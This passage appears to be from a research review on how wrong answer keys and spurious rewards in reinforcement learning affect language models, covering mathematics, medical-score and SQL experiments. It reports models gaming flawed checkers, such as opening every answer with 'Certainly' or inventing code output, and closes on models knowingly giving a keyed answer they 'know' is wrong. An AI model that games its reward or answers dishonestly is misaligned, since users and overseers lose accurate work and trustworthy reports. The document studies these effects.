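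In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how patterned reward errors affect GRPO-style training. They gave two small models sums with several decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and altered the checking program in controlled ways. With a perfect checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Randomly flipping the checker's verdicts slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy, as Rad and colleagues' theory predicts.

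Rejecting correct answers according to a pattern also caused only a delay. In the most extreme case, the program rejected every response in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then kept improving at arithmetic.

Accepting wrong answers according to a pattern was worse. One program accepted answers that were close to the true total. The models soon learned to get close, and by about step 50 nearly every rollout earned the reward, so there were no differences left to compare and learning stalled. Another program accepted any response that contained the word "Certainly". The models began their responses with it, and learning stalled again. When the word was "python", they wrote imitation computer code, made up its output, and lost almost all their ability to do the sums.

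The outcome depended mostly on how common the rewarded habit was at the start and whether it tended to accompany correct answers. A habit that tended to accompany wrong answers led to collapse if it was common and usually died out if it was rare. Rare habits could die out even though GRPO strongly reinforces rare matches, because the correct answer still earned the reward on every sum and competed with the habit. On a wrongly keyed question, the correct answer earns nothing, so only other questions can make the habit die out, and in the methadone case few of them would.

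Overall error rates predicted the models' performance poorly. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the true total, the program accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than when it accepted them on both sides, yet the models ended up worse because they learned to overestimate or underestimate. Developers most need to know whether the errors in a dataset's keys follow a pattern, and an auditor who reports only that 2% of the keys are wrong leaves that out.

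The experiment was simplified in that its errors came from the checking program rather than the answer keys, and each error pattern applied to every question in the set. A faulty medical formula affects only one topic, so any collapse would probably be confined to that topic and might not show in an average score.

### Why wrong keys can gain weight as the model improves

The noise rate is the share of wrong keys in the whole dataset, but training updates come only from questions where some rollouts match the key and others don't. The share of wrong keys among those questions can be quite different, and it can change during training.

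At any point in training, many questions produce no update. Bay and Yearick used a Llama model's recorded success rates on 215,608 maths problems to estimate how often eight sampled answers to a problem would be all right or all wrong. They estimated that this would happen for 44% of the problems. As a model improves, it gets more questions right every time, and these stop producing updates. In their simulation, the share of questions producing no update rose towards 100%.

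A wrongly keyed question is less likely to drop out in this way. When the key is right, training on that question and on others moves the model towards the same answer, so the model soon gives it every time. When the key is wrong, training on the question rewards the wrong answer while training on other questions favours the correct one, which can keep the rollouts split for much longer.

These numbers are invented to show the effect. A training set has 1,000 questions, and 50 of them (5%) have wrong keys. After some training, the model always answers 760 of the 950 correctly keyed questions correctly, so only the other 190 still produce updates. Of the 50 wrongly keyed questions, 30 still produce updates and 20 no longer do.

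| | Sound keys | Wrong keys | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole training set | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Questions that still give updates | 190 | 30 | 13.6% |

The dataset hasn't changed, but the share of wrong keys among the questions that still teach the model anything has nearly tripled. If training continued until 40 sound questions and 25 wrongly keyed ones were left, the share would be 38%. A filter raised the error rate in Humanity's Last Exam in the same way, except that here the filtering happens as the model learns. Similarly, about two-fifths of the MedQA questions that o1 missed were flawed.

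The share of wrong keys among the questions that give an update doesn't always rise. Suppose a model gave the correct option in 90% of its rollouts on every question, whatever the key, and spread its mistakes evenly over the other three options. In groups of eight, 57% of the sound questions would give an update, but only 24% of the wrongly keyed ones would, because the model would seldom choose the particular wrong option in the key. If 5% of all questions had wrong keys, they would make up only about 2% of the questions that give an update. The share rises only if the model keeps choosing the wrong answers in the keys after it has mastered most of the sound questions. An outdated rule that appears all over the model's training data could well have that effect, but a random typo in an easy question probably won't.

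Two common ways of saving computing time strengthen the effect where it exists. The RLVR algorithm DAPO discards unanimous groups and draws new questions until the batch is full. In the invented example, about 14% of the questions in each batch would then have wrong keys, instead of 5%, and the model would train on those questions more often. Other developers filter the questions in advance. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) had each model attempt every question 16 times before training and kept only those it solved between 1 and 15 times. In a dataset with wrong keys, such a rule removes the keys that the model never matches, which would only have wasted time. It also removes the easiest sound questions and keeps most of the active wrong keys.

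A wrongly keyed question can also stop contributing to the update because the model has learned the wrong answer and now gives it every time. Every rollout then earns a reward of 1, so in the training records the question looks the same as a correctly keyed one that the model has mastered. Rahman and colleagues saw signs of this in a Llama model that they trained on maths with different rates of corrupted keys. Its training reward followed nearly the same curve at every rate, even where its scores on separate tests suffered.

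## What happened when models were trained on deliberately wrong answers?

The first experiments with deliberately wrong answers seemed to show that the answer key hardly matters. Another team then found that many of the supposedly wrong answers were right, and that truly wrong ones make a model less accurate. Researchers still disagree about how much harm wrong answers do at realistic error rates, and almost all the evidence comes from mathematics.

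### Gains from wrong and random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model with seven billion parameters and extra training in mathematics. They compared correct keys with four other rewards:

- Majority vote: the model answered each question 64 times before training, and its most common answer became the key.
- Incorrect labels: the team kept only the questions on which the most common answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for giving that wrong answer.
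- Random: each response had a 50% chance of earning the reward, whatever it said.
- Format: a response earned the reward if it put any answer in the box meant for the final answer.

The main test was MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, on which the model scored about 49% before training.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct keys | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | 24.1 |
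| Random | 21.4 |
| Format | 13.8 |

Every reward produced a large gain, mostly within the first 50 training steps. Under Rad and colleagues' theory, however, the model should learn nothing from a coin-flip reward, which has a *J* of 0, and should get worse when only wrong answers are rewarded.

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models and found that the results depended on the model family. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with incorrect labels, but Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse. The two OLMo models made significant gains only with correct keys. The wrong rewards therefore can't have taught the Qwen models much mathematics, and their gains must have come from abilities they already had.

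Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied randomly flipped rewards in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. Zhu and Kang report that the team flipped up to 40% of the rewards and still improved a model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 67%, and that it put the loss from random rewards at only about 3%. The improvement is less surprising than Shao and colleagues' result, because flipping 40% of rewards at random leaves *J* at 0.2, which is still positive. It is also weak evidence about the effect of wrong keys, because they reward the same wrong answer every time.

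### Why did random rewards help Qwen?

Shao and colleagues first pointed to a behavior they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in its answers to 65% of the MATH-500 problems, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those problems right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with any of the spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Prompting the model to write code also raised its score, which suggests that writing code helps.

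Greater use of code can't explain the whole gain from random rewards, though. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points, but the rise in code use from 65% to 90% of answers would have added only about 8 points if answers with code and answers without it had each stayed as accurate as before.

Shao and colleagues explain in a 2026 revision that the habit could grow under random rewards because of a part of GRPO called clipping. Clipping limits how far an update can move each word's probability, typically to within 20% of its starting value. Random rewards push a word's probability up and down equally often, but a word that starts at 85% can't reach its upper limit, which would be 102%. Clipping can therefore limit the word's falls but not its rises, so the word tends to become more likely. Over many updates, this strengthens the model's existing habits.

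Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed instead that the model had memorised the test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released in 2025, after the Qwen model, Qwen's exact completion rate fell to zero. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math's technical report acknowledges that contamination is possible because the training and validation problems in the wider MATH collection are so similar.

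*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) raises the question of why the model didn't score higher before training if it had memorised the problems. Wu and colleagues answer that the standard chat template, the fixed text that surrounds each question, lowered its score. The untrained model scored much higher without the template, and most of the apparent gain from training only brought it up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) made a similar objection in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. They argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which are easy to add.

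Wu and colleagues then tested the rewards on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards. With random rewards or incorrect labels, its gains were small and unstable on five-step problems and faded on ten-step ones. When the team rewarded every wrong answer and no right ones, the model's performance collapsed. This is good evidence that the gains on MATH-500 depended on that test, though arithmetic is a narrow kind of mathematics. The correct reward also gave partial credit for close answers, unlike an ordinary answer key.

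Shao and colleagues' own results also support this. They tested the models on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, whose questions were newer than any of the models. Correct keys had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Memorisation may not be the full explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, cites evidence that random rewards also help some models outside the Qwen family and that the clipping effect is too small to teach a model much, and it treats the question as open. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave an OLMo model coin-flip rewards for its answers to strings of random text. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also told the model to solve a maths problem, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. The researchers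 suggest that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour a model already has, and that some of the random updates then reinforce it.

Under any of these explanations, a large gain on MATH-500 is weak evidence that wrong keys are harmless. If rewards assigned at random add 21 points, a method that adds 24 may have taught the model very little. Shao and colleagues recommend that researchers test new methods on several model families and include spurious rewards as a control.

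### Many of the wrong answers were right

Zhu and Kang checked a random sample of 20 supposedly incorrect labels from Shao and colleagues' experiment and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset recorded only one. In other cases, the label was the recorded answer in a different form, and the checking program had failed to match the two. Some of the model's rewards were therefore for correct answers.

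To build a set of truly wrong labels, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem. A program compared the labels with these lists, and GPT-5 checked for matches the program had missed. The researchers inspected 100 of GPT-5's verdicts by hand, revised its instructions to address the mistakes they found, and repeated the process. They found no mistakes in the last sample of 100. In all, they removed 16.4% of the labels and kept 12,769 problems.

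Some correct labels probably remain. If only 16.4% of the original labels had been correct, a random sample of 20 would include eight or more correct labels about 1% of the time. GPT-5 Pro may have missed valid answers to some problems, and Zhu and Kang describe 16% as a minimum.

Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set. When every key was wrong, the model scored lower than it did with correct keys, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, an easier competition. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the gap on MATH-500 was 5.0 points. Removing the correct labels may explain much of the difference, but Zhu and Kang also chose their own batch size, group size and learning rate.

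Training on the wrong keys helped no more than rewarding format alone. On some tests, the model trained on them did slightly worse than one rewarded for putting anything in the answer box.

Zhu and Kang also mixed correct and wrong keys in different proportions. When 10% of the keys were wrong, average accuracy was 1.5 points lower than after training on correct keys only, and the loss grew steadily to 9.8 points when all the keys were wrong. They conclude that no proportion of wrong keys is safe. The steady decline makes a real effect more likely, though a 1.5-point loss alone could be chance. Algorithms designed to resist wrong keys did little to reduce the losses.

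Training on wrong keys had two other effects that a single accuracy score would not show. When the models could make several attempts at each problem, the one trained on wrong keys solved fewer problems than the untrained model, by up to 6.1 points. It had become more likely to repeat its usual answer instead of finding another. Its reasoning was also shorter. Its responses to AIME problems averaged 932 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 1,343 for the model trained on correct keys.

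The model did worst when Zhu and Kang replaced each key with a random whole number between 1 and 1,000. It ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting score, even though they stopped the training early. A random key almost never rewards a correct answer, whereas Shao and colleagues' random rewards did so half the time.

Zhu and Kang don't explain in detail why performance collapsed when the keys were random numbers. The model would rarely match a random number, but the few matches may have caused the collapse. A single match in a group of 16 rollouts has an advantage of +3.87, and here it nearly always rewards an error that matched the key by chance. In an ordinary dataset, correct keys would offset these updates, but this set had none.

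### A more reassuring result

Rahman and colleagues found that models can tolerate quite a lot of wrong answer keys in training. For each model, they chose 2,048 questions that it answered correctly on some attempts but not all, and gave a random share of them wrong keys. Each wrong key was the model's most frequent wrong answer in 96 attempts at the question.

Up to a noise rate of 30%, most models scored about as well as they did with clean keys. At higher rates, the results depended on the model and the subject. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science up to 70%. Llama models got worse on both subjects at rates of 50% and above. A Qwen model also got worse at those rates on graph puzzles, which are rare in the text models learn from.

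The science experiment is the closest of these to the exam sets audited earlier. Its training questions covered physics, chemistry and biology, and the models had to write their own answers. Rahman and colleagues tested them on GPQA Diamond, on 50 hard questions held back from the same collection, and on science questions from three other sets. They plot the effect of noise as curves but give no figures for the loss at each rate, so "close to clean" could still mean a loss of a point or two.

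An automatic checker alone labelled answers as wrong, as in Shao and colleagues' experiment, so some of the "wrong" keys were probably right. If the same 16.4% of them were right, a nominal noise rate of 30% was really about 25%, and 70% was about 59%. The share could be higher in science, because the checker was built for mathematics and might treat two names for the same compound as different answers.

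The Qwen models may also have tolerated wrong keys because they needed very few correct ones. When Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on just eight science questions with clean keys, it gained 14.5 points on the held-back questions and 16.9 on GPQA Diamond. At the same stage of training, a model trained on 2,048 questions was only 1.1 points ahead on average across the two tests. A model can't learn much science from eight questions, so the training must mainly have helped it use what it already knew. At a 70% noise rate, more than 600 of the 2,048 questions still had their original keys, far more than the model seems to have needed.

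Llama3.2-3B gained less from eight science questions, and it scored 5.1 points higher with the larger set. In mathematics, its reasoning often didn't support its correct answers, which suggests that it was memorising answers. That would explain why it learned wrong answer keys about as easily as correct ones.

To test whether better preparation would help, Rahman and colleagues trained a base version of the same Llama model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and then on worked solutions with full reasoning. This model improved on mathematics even at a 70% noise rate, while Meta's standard instruction-tuned version stayed flat or got worse. The difference between Qwen and Llama therefore seems to come from their earlier training rather than their design.

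### Keys the model gives and keys it never gives

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer Qwen model, on 800 mathematics problems and compared two kinds of wrong key. Inactive keys were text the model was very unlikely to write, and active keys were wrong answers it had just given. The table shows the results for plain GRPO. The mathematics score is the average of six tests, and the other score is the average of three tests that are mostly or entirely multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge (school science), GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

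| Noise rate | Mathematics, inactive keys | Mathematics, active keys | Other tests, inactive keys | Other tests, active keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8 | 24.8 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Active keys did more harm at every noise rate, as the theory predicts. The model still finished well above its starting score with 70% active keys, and fell below it only at 90%. The table has no row for clean keys, so we can't tell from it how much the first 10% of noise lowered the score.

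The inactive results for mathematics are odd because the smaller loss of useful questions lowered the score more. Going from a 10% rate to a 30% rate cut the useful questions from 720 to 560 and lowered the score by 5.8 points. Going from 30% to 90% removed another 480 questions but lowered the score by only 2.5 more points. The score of 44.5 may have come from an unusually successful run.

Active keys also lowered scores outside mathematics. As the noise rate rose from 10% to 70%, the average mathematics score fell by 3.2 points and the average on the other tests fell by 10.1. On ARC-Challenge, the score fell from 84.6% to 66.2% with active keys and from 86.3% to 83.4% with inactive ones. None of the training questions were about school science, so the wrong keys must have affected the model more generally.

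Active wrong keys may have affected how the model answers questions rather than what it knows. Before training, it scored 14.1% on GPQA Diamond, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer. Part of the later gain could therefore come from learning to finish with a clear answer, and active wrong keys may have disrupted that learning.

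The extra harm from active keys also varied between models. At a 50% noise rate, the small Qwen model scored only 0.6 points lower on mathematics with active keys than with inactive ones. The difference was 2.7 points with 4,000 training problems instead of 800. It was 6.3 points for a larger Qwen model and 6.1 for a Llama model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers.

### Can the results be reconciled?

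Zhu and Kang call noisy data "destructive", while Rahman and colleagues call training robust to moderate noise. Their measurements differ less than these descriptions suggest. Zhu and Kang's model lost 1.5 points at a 10% noise rate, a small loss that another team might well describe as close to clean training. The clearer disagreement is about Qwen at high noise rates, where the experiments differed in several ways.

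| | Zhu and Kang | Rahman and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5 and Llama, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Source of wrong keys | The model's most common answer, when wrong | The model's most frequent wrong answer | A wrong answer just given (active keys) |
| Correct answers removed from the wrong keys | Yes, by GPT-5 and manual checks | Not beyond the automatic checker | Not described |
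| Training questions | About 12,800 | 2,048 | 800 |
| Rollouts per question | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

Model family explains why the Qwen and Llama results differ within Rahman and colleagues' study, but it can't explain why Zhu and Kang found more harm. Zhu and Kang used a Qwen model trained heavily on mathematics, the kind that wrong answers harmed least in Rahman and colleagues' study.

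How the wrong keys were chosen is a more likely explanation. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys were the answers the model gave most often. Rahman and colleagues used the most frequent wrong answer to questions that the model sometimes got right, so on many of them the model could still have given the correct answer more often. It would then have matched those wrong keys less often, and training would have reinforced them less.

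The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also five times higher in Zhu and Kang's experiment. Larger updates could have made the model settle on wrong answers sooner, though nobody has tested this by changing the learning rate alone. Clipping probably can't explain the tolerance that Rahman and colleagues found, because it takes effect only when an algorithm makes several updates from the same batch of rollouts, and they made just one.

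More data seems to help when the noise rate stays the same. When half the problems had active wrong keys, Yang and colleagues' model scored 35.5 on mathematics after training on 800 problems (400 with correct keys) and 37.8 after training on 4,000 (2,000 with correct keys). But Zhu and Kang had the most training data of the three teams and still found steady losses, so dataset size alone doesn't determine how much wrong keys hurt performance.

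Chance may account for some of the rest. The published comparisons appear to use one training run per setting, and two runs with identical data can end several points apart. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Repeating each run a few times would show whether differences of one or two points are real.

### From mathematics to multiple choice

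Nearly all of these experiments trained models on free-response mathematics problems. Rahman and colleagues used science questions, which are closer in subject to medical exams, but these were also free-response. Yang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions only for testing. None of these teams trained a model on multiple-choice medical or legal questions with deliberately wrong keys.

For such questions, Yang and colleagues' active keys are probably the better guide, since wrong options are easy to match. The graph puzzles are another reason for caution, because Qwen tolerated 70% noise in subjects it already handled well, but not in one that was rare in its training data. A model trained on thousands of pages about common infections may tolerate wrong keys on that subject, as Qwen did in mathematics, but on Taiwanese property law it may behave more like Qwen on the graph puzzles.

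A direct test would be fairly simple. A team could change 3%, 10% and 30% of MedQA's training keys to the wrong option that the model chooses most often, train two model families several times at each rate, and score them on the test questions that Saab and colleagues' physicians accepted. Runs with a format-only reward would show how much of any gain came from learning to answer in the expected form. The 3% runs would matter most to developers because that is close to the rate of wrong keys the physicians found.

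## What happened when models were trained on real annotation errors?

Two groups, one working on medical scores and the other on database queries, have corrected part of a dataset and trained models on both the original and the corrected version. In both fields, models learned from the uncorrected data but scored roughly 6 to 16 points lower on the main tests than models trained on the corrected data. In the medical experiment, part of that gap probably comes from how the team measured it.

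### The MedCalc-Bench experiment

Ye and colleagues used GRPO to train two copies of Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with eight billion parameters, on the same 4,593 MedCalc-Bench questions. They rewarded one copy for matching the original answer keys and the other for matching keys they had recomputed with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Everything else was the same, including the order of the questions.

Each training step used 256 questions with eight rollouts per question, so 300 steps came to about 17 passes through the data. The models had no calculator or web search. A response earned 0.1 for an answer the program could read, and another 0.9 if the answer was within 5% of the key. The team left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so a lone match with a wrong key had less influence than under standard GRPO.

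| Test | Trained on original keys | Trained on recomputed keys | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cases that physicians worked out | 38.4% | 51.9% | 13.5 |
| 887 test questions, graded by the recomputed keys | 62.6% | 71.4% | 8.7 |
| MedQA | 78.2% | 78.4% to 79.2% | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| MedCalc-Bench v1.2 | 62.9% to 63.0% | 63.1% to 64.1% | 0.2 to 1.1 |
| MedCalc-Bench-Verified | 61.6% to 62.3% | 63.0% to 64.2% | 1.4 to 1.9 |

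The ranges cover two settings for how randomly the model picks its words, and the 8.7 is the difference before rounding.

Before training, the model matched the physicians on 28% of the 50 cases. Training on the original keys raised its score by 10.4 points, even though some of those keys were wrong, while training on the recomputed keys raised it by 23.9 points. The original keys matched the physicians on only 20% of the 50 cases, so the model trained on them did not simply learn to reproduce the mistakes of the pipeline that made them. The correct keys in that training set presumably taught it to read notes and apply formulas more carefully.

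### How far to trust the two main figures

The team chose the 50 cases from the 286 disputed test questions and favoured the largest disagreements, so the cases are not typical patients. If the 13.5-point difference held for all 286 and there was no difference on the 601 questions where the keys agreed, the difference over all 887 would be about 4.4 points.

The sample is also small, so a difference of 13.5 points is about seven cases, and a single physician decided the correct answer to each. If the two models had disagreed in 13 cases, with one right in ten and the other right in the other three, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time.

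With 887 test questions, chance is a much weaker explanation for the difference in scores, but the same Gemini procedure produced both the test keys and the recomputed training keys. Where a question left the date or the formula open, a model trained on the recomputed keys could learn which choice Gemini usually makes and earn credit for it in the test. A model that reproduced every original key perfectly would score only 67.8%, because that is how often the two sets of keys agree. In an earlier version of the paper, Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not strictly like for like. They argue that if the two sets of keys were interchangeable, the models would have scored about the same. The result does show that the keys are not interchangeable, but it is weaker evidence about how many more patients' scores the model trained on recomputed keys would get right.

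### Questions that have no answer

The prompt allowed the models to reply that a score could not be computed. The grading program accepted this reply only if it matched the answer key. No question has this answer in the original keys, but in the recomputed keys 5.7% of the training questions and 66 of the 887 test questions (7.4%) do. Therefore, only the copy of the model trained on the recomputed keys earned rewards for correctly declining to answer.

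If the first copy got all 66 of those test questions right and the second got none, they would account for 7.4 of the 8.7 points. Their actual contribution is probably smaller but could still be most of the difference. The 50 physician cases contain a higher proportion of these questions, because the team ranked "cannot be computed" as the largest possible disagreement. In 16 of the 50, the physician's answer was not a number, apparently mostly because the note did not support one. The whole seven-case difference could lie within those 16.

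Learning never to decline a question is harmful, because a doctor would rather hear that the albumin level is missing than receive a score based on an invented one. But it is a narrower problem than poor calculation, and a developer could reduce it by removing the unanswerable questions, without recomputing the answers to the rest.

### One run per set of keys

The main comparison used one training run for each set of keys. Ye and colleagues also tried three values each of the learning rate and the penalty for moving away from the original model, and the recomputed keys gave the better result in all nine combinations. If the keys made no difference and the nine comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 512. The comparisons were not fully independent, since they used the same data and test questions, but the direction of the effect is fairly certain. Its size is less certain,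 and nobody has repeated the experiment with a larger model or one from another family.

The results on the other three tests suggest a smaller effect. On average, the model trained on original keys scored 0.93 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 1.5. That interval is about as wide as it would be if all 150,048 answers were independent, but the answers came from 3,126 questions and three versions of one model, so the true uncertainty is larger.

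Ye and colleagues expected a smaller difference on these tests, because the training concentrated on one kind of task and what a small model learns may not transfer much to others. This is a good explanation for MedQA, which has a different task, but it is less convincing for the two revisions of MedCalc-Bench. Their task is still to calculate medical scores from notes, although the dataset's makers replaced about 70% of the original test questions and annotations.

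The 8.7 points may mostly reflect Gemini's conventions and the unanswerable questions. The revised keys may also have kept some of the original scripts' mistakes, which would favour the model trained on the original keys. For ordinary medical calculations, training on the original keys probably lowered the score by somewhere between one and nine points.

### Errors in database queries

The second experiment used BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn plain English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each example has a question, a database and a reference query. A grading program runs the model's query and the reference query and compares the results, so the reference query serves as the answer key.

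Zhu and Kang drew 600 examples at random from BIRD's training set. One member of the team proposed corrections to each, a second checked them, and a third settled disagreements. The team found that 372 examples (62%) needed correction, then trained five models on the original and corrected versions, making ten passes through the data with 16 rollouts per question. The models had 32 billion to 685 billion parameters and came from Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek.

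All five did worse with the original examples, by 5.7 to 12.1 points. The test was a set of 498 BIRD questions of which the company Arcwise had corrected 161. With a test of that size, the smallest of these differences could be partly chance, but it is unlikely that chance would push all five models in the same direction. The loss was also not confined to small models. (The file names suggest that the corrected set had 588 examples instead of 600. If so, the models trained on corrected data did better with slightly less of it.)

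In this experiment, people corrected the training data and a different organisation corrected the test, which avoids the main weakness of the medical experiment. The test may still contain errors, because *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) audited the same 498 questions and found faults in about 52% of them, while Arcwise corrected 32%.

In a later, larger study from the same group, *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026), SQL experts corrected about 2,500 BIRD examples in two to four rounds, and 61% needed changes. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters scored 11 to 16 points higher when trained on these examples than when trained on BIRD's original training set. The two training sets may have differed in their questions as well as their answer keys, so this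 comparison is less controlled than the one with 600 examples. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, an earlier version of the study reported gains of 8.2 to 13.9 points.

The gains carried over to other tests much better than the gains in medicine did. On two parts of Spider2, a separate collection of database questions, the model trained on corrected examples scored 12 and 14 points higher. It can't have achieved this just by learning the habits of the people who corrected BIRD.

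No comparable experiment seems to exist for law or for science exams.

### Do real errors cost more than invented ones?

Zhu and Kang also ran the mathematics experiments with invented wrong keys, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| Errors | Share of training questions affected | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, mathematics | 10% | 1.5 |
| Invented, mathematics | 50% | 3.1 to 7.3 |
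| Invented, mathematics | 100% | 8.5 to 10.0 |
| Real, database queries | 62% | 5.7 to 12.1 |
| Real, medical scores | Perhaps a quarter | 8.7 on the main test, about 1 on the others |

The 50% figures come from five modified algorithms, which did about as well as plain GRPO. The medical share is a guess based on the test set.

Real errors appear to lower scores more than invented ones, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The results for database queries overlap with those for 50% invented errors. The loss in the main medical result is well above what Rahman and colleagues found for invented errors, where most models lost little at a noise rate of 30%, but the losses on the other medical tests are not. Points on different tests are also not equivalent. Qwen's mathematics scores rose by many points even when the reward was only for putting an answer in a box, which limited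 how much of the gain wrong keys could remove.

How often the models gave the wrong keyed answers can't easily explain a higher cost. Zhu and Kang's invented keys were the model's own favourite mistakes, which makes them active almost by design. In the terms that Yang and colleagues introduced, real wrong keys are a mixture. Two of the faulty MedCalc-Bench questions mentioned earlier illustrate this:

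- Where GPT-4 confused haemoglobin with albumin, the question asks for an anion gap (a measure of acid in the blood), and the key is −2.75. The note gives no albumin level, and a model that assumed a normal one of 4 would get 30, so it would almost never match the key.
- For the patient with low blood sugar, the key to the sodium correction is 139.392, which is what the formula gives. A model that applies the formula without asking whether it suits the patient will match this key every time.

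The first kind of wrong key wastes a question, and the second rewards careless use of a formula. If many real annotation errors are of the first kind, real errors should do less harm than invented ones at the same rate.

A better-supported explanation, at least for BIRD, is that the corrections improved the questions as well as the answer keys. Zhu and Choi's experts changed 52% of the reference queries, 26% of the questions and 18% of the background notes that accompany the questions. A model trained on the corrected set therefore had both clearer questions and more accurate rewards, whereas experiments with invented errors leave the questions unchanged. The model's lead was 16 points on a version of the test that kept the faulty questions and notes, and 11 points on a version that corrected them, so the better questions did more than prepare it for clean tests. This explanation doesn't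 apply to MedCalc-Bench, because Ye and colleagues changed only the keys.

Errors that follow a pattern are another plausible cause. Zhu and Choi's checklist for reference queries includes ties, duplicates, missing values and unnecessary columns, which queries can mishandle in the same way across many databases. If several reference queries return one winner when two are tied, a model can learn to ignore ties everywhere. MedCalc-Bench's faulty scripts and its lack of any "cannot be computed" keys are also patterned errors. Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment supports this explanation, but neither the medical nor the database experiment separated patterned errors from isolated ones. Correcting only the faulty scripts in one training run and only the misread values in another would separate them.

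The effect of wrong keys probably depends on the subject too. A model that already knows how to solve algebra problems needs little from the keys. But the person who wrote a database question may have wanted duplicates removed or particular columns shown, and a model can learn such conventions only from the examples. Likewise, when a medical score has two published versions, a model can learn which one to use only from the examples. This would fit with Rahman and colleagues' finding that Qwen tolerated far more wrong keys in mathematics than in graph puzzles, though no one has tested the idea with real errors.

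Two features of the training could have increased the losses regardless of where the errors came from, and the first is repetition. The models made ten passes through the BIRD examples and about 17 through MedCalc-Bench, compared with three in Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiments. Even in those experiments, the model trained only on wrong keys peaked around step 200 of 600 and then declined.

The other is lenient marking. Zhu and Choi found that comparing query results gave an average false positive rate of 32.8%, because a wrong query can return the right rows from one particular database. This also affects training on corrected examples. It would lower *J*, Rad and colleagues' measure of reward quality, from 1 to about 0.67 even if every key were correct, leaving less room for errors in the keys.

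## Can a model learn to give the keyed answer while knowing it is wrong?

A model that trains on a faulty rule may lose the correct one. It might instead keep the correct answer but give the keyed one because that earns the reward. "Knowing" here means only that the model produces the correct answer in its working, or when the question is asked differently. Anthropic has observed a model knowingly giving the keyed answer on individual questions whose wrong keys it had memorised. Whether wrong keys can teach this as a general habit is much less clear, because the most relevant experiments did not use wrong keys.

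### Why predicting the key can pay

In the earlier methadone example, 40 of the 10,000 questions were on dose conversion. Of their keys, 30 followed an outdated US rule and 10 followed the current one. A model that could tell which rule each key followed, perhaps from the name of a state or a question bank's phrasing, would earn the reward on all 40. The reward is the same whether a model has lost the current rule or still has it and doesn't use it.

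Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, described this kind of problem formally. Each state has a true reward, which reflects what the designers want, and an observed reward, which is what the learner receives. A corruption function *C* connects them:

observed reward = *C*ₛ(true reward).

The subscript *s* means the distortion can differ from state to state. For an exam question, the state is the question plus the model's answer, and a wrong key swaps the rewards for the correct answer and the keyed one.

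Everitt and colleagues also proved that if the corruption can take any form, no learner can be reliably good. For every possible world, there is another in which the true rewards are reversed and the corruption function changes to match, so the learner observes the same rewards in both. It therefore behaves the same way in both, and the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. The methadone rewards, for example, fit a world where the old rule is outdated and 30 keys are wrong, but they also fit one where the old rule is still correct and 10 keys are wrong.

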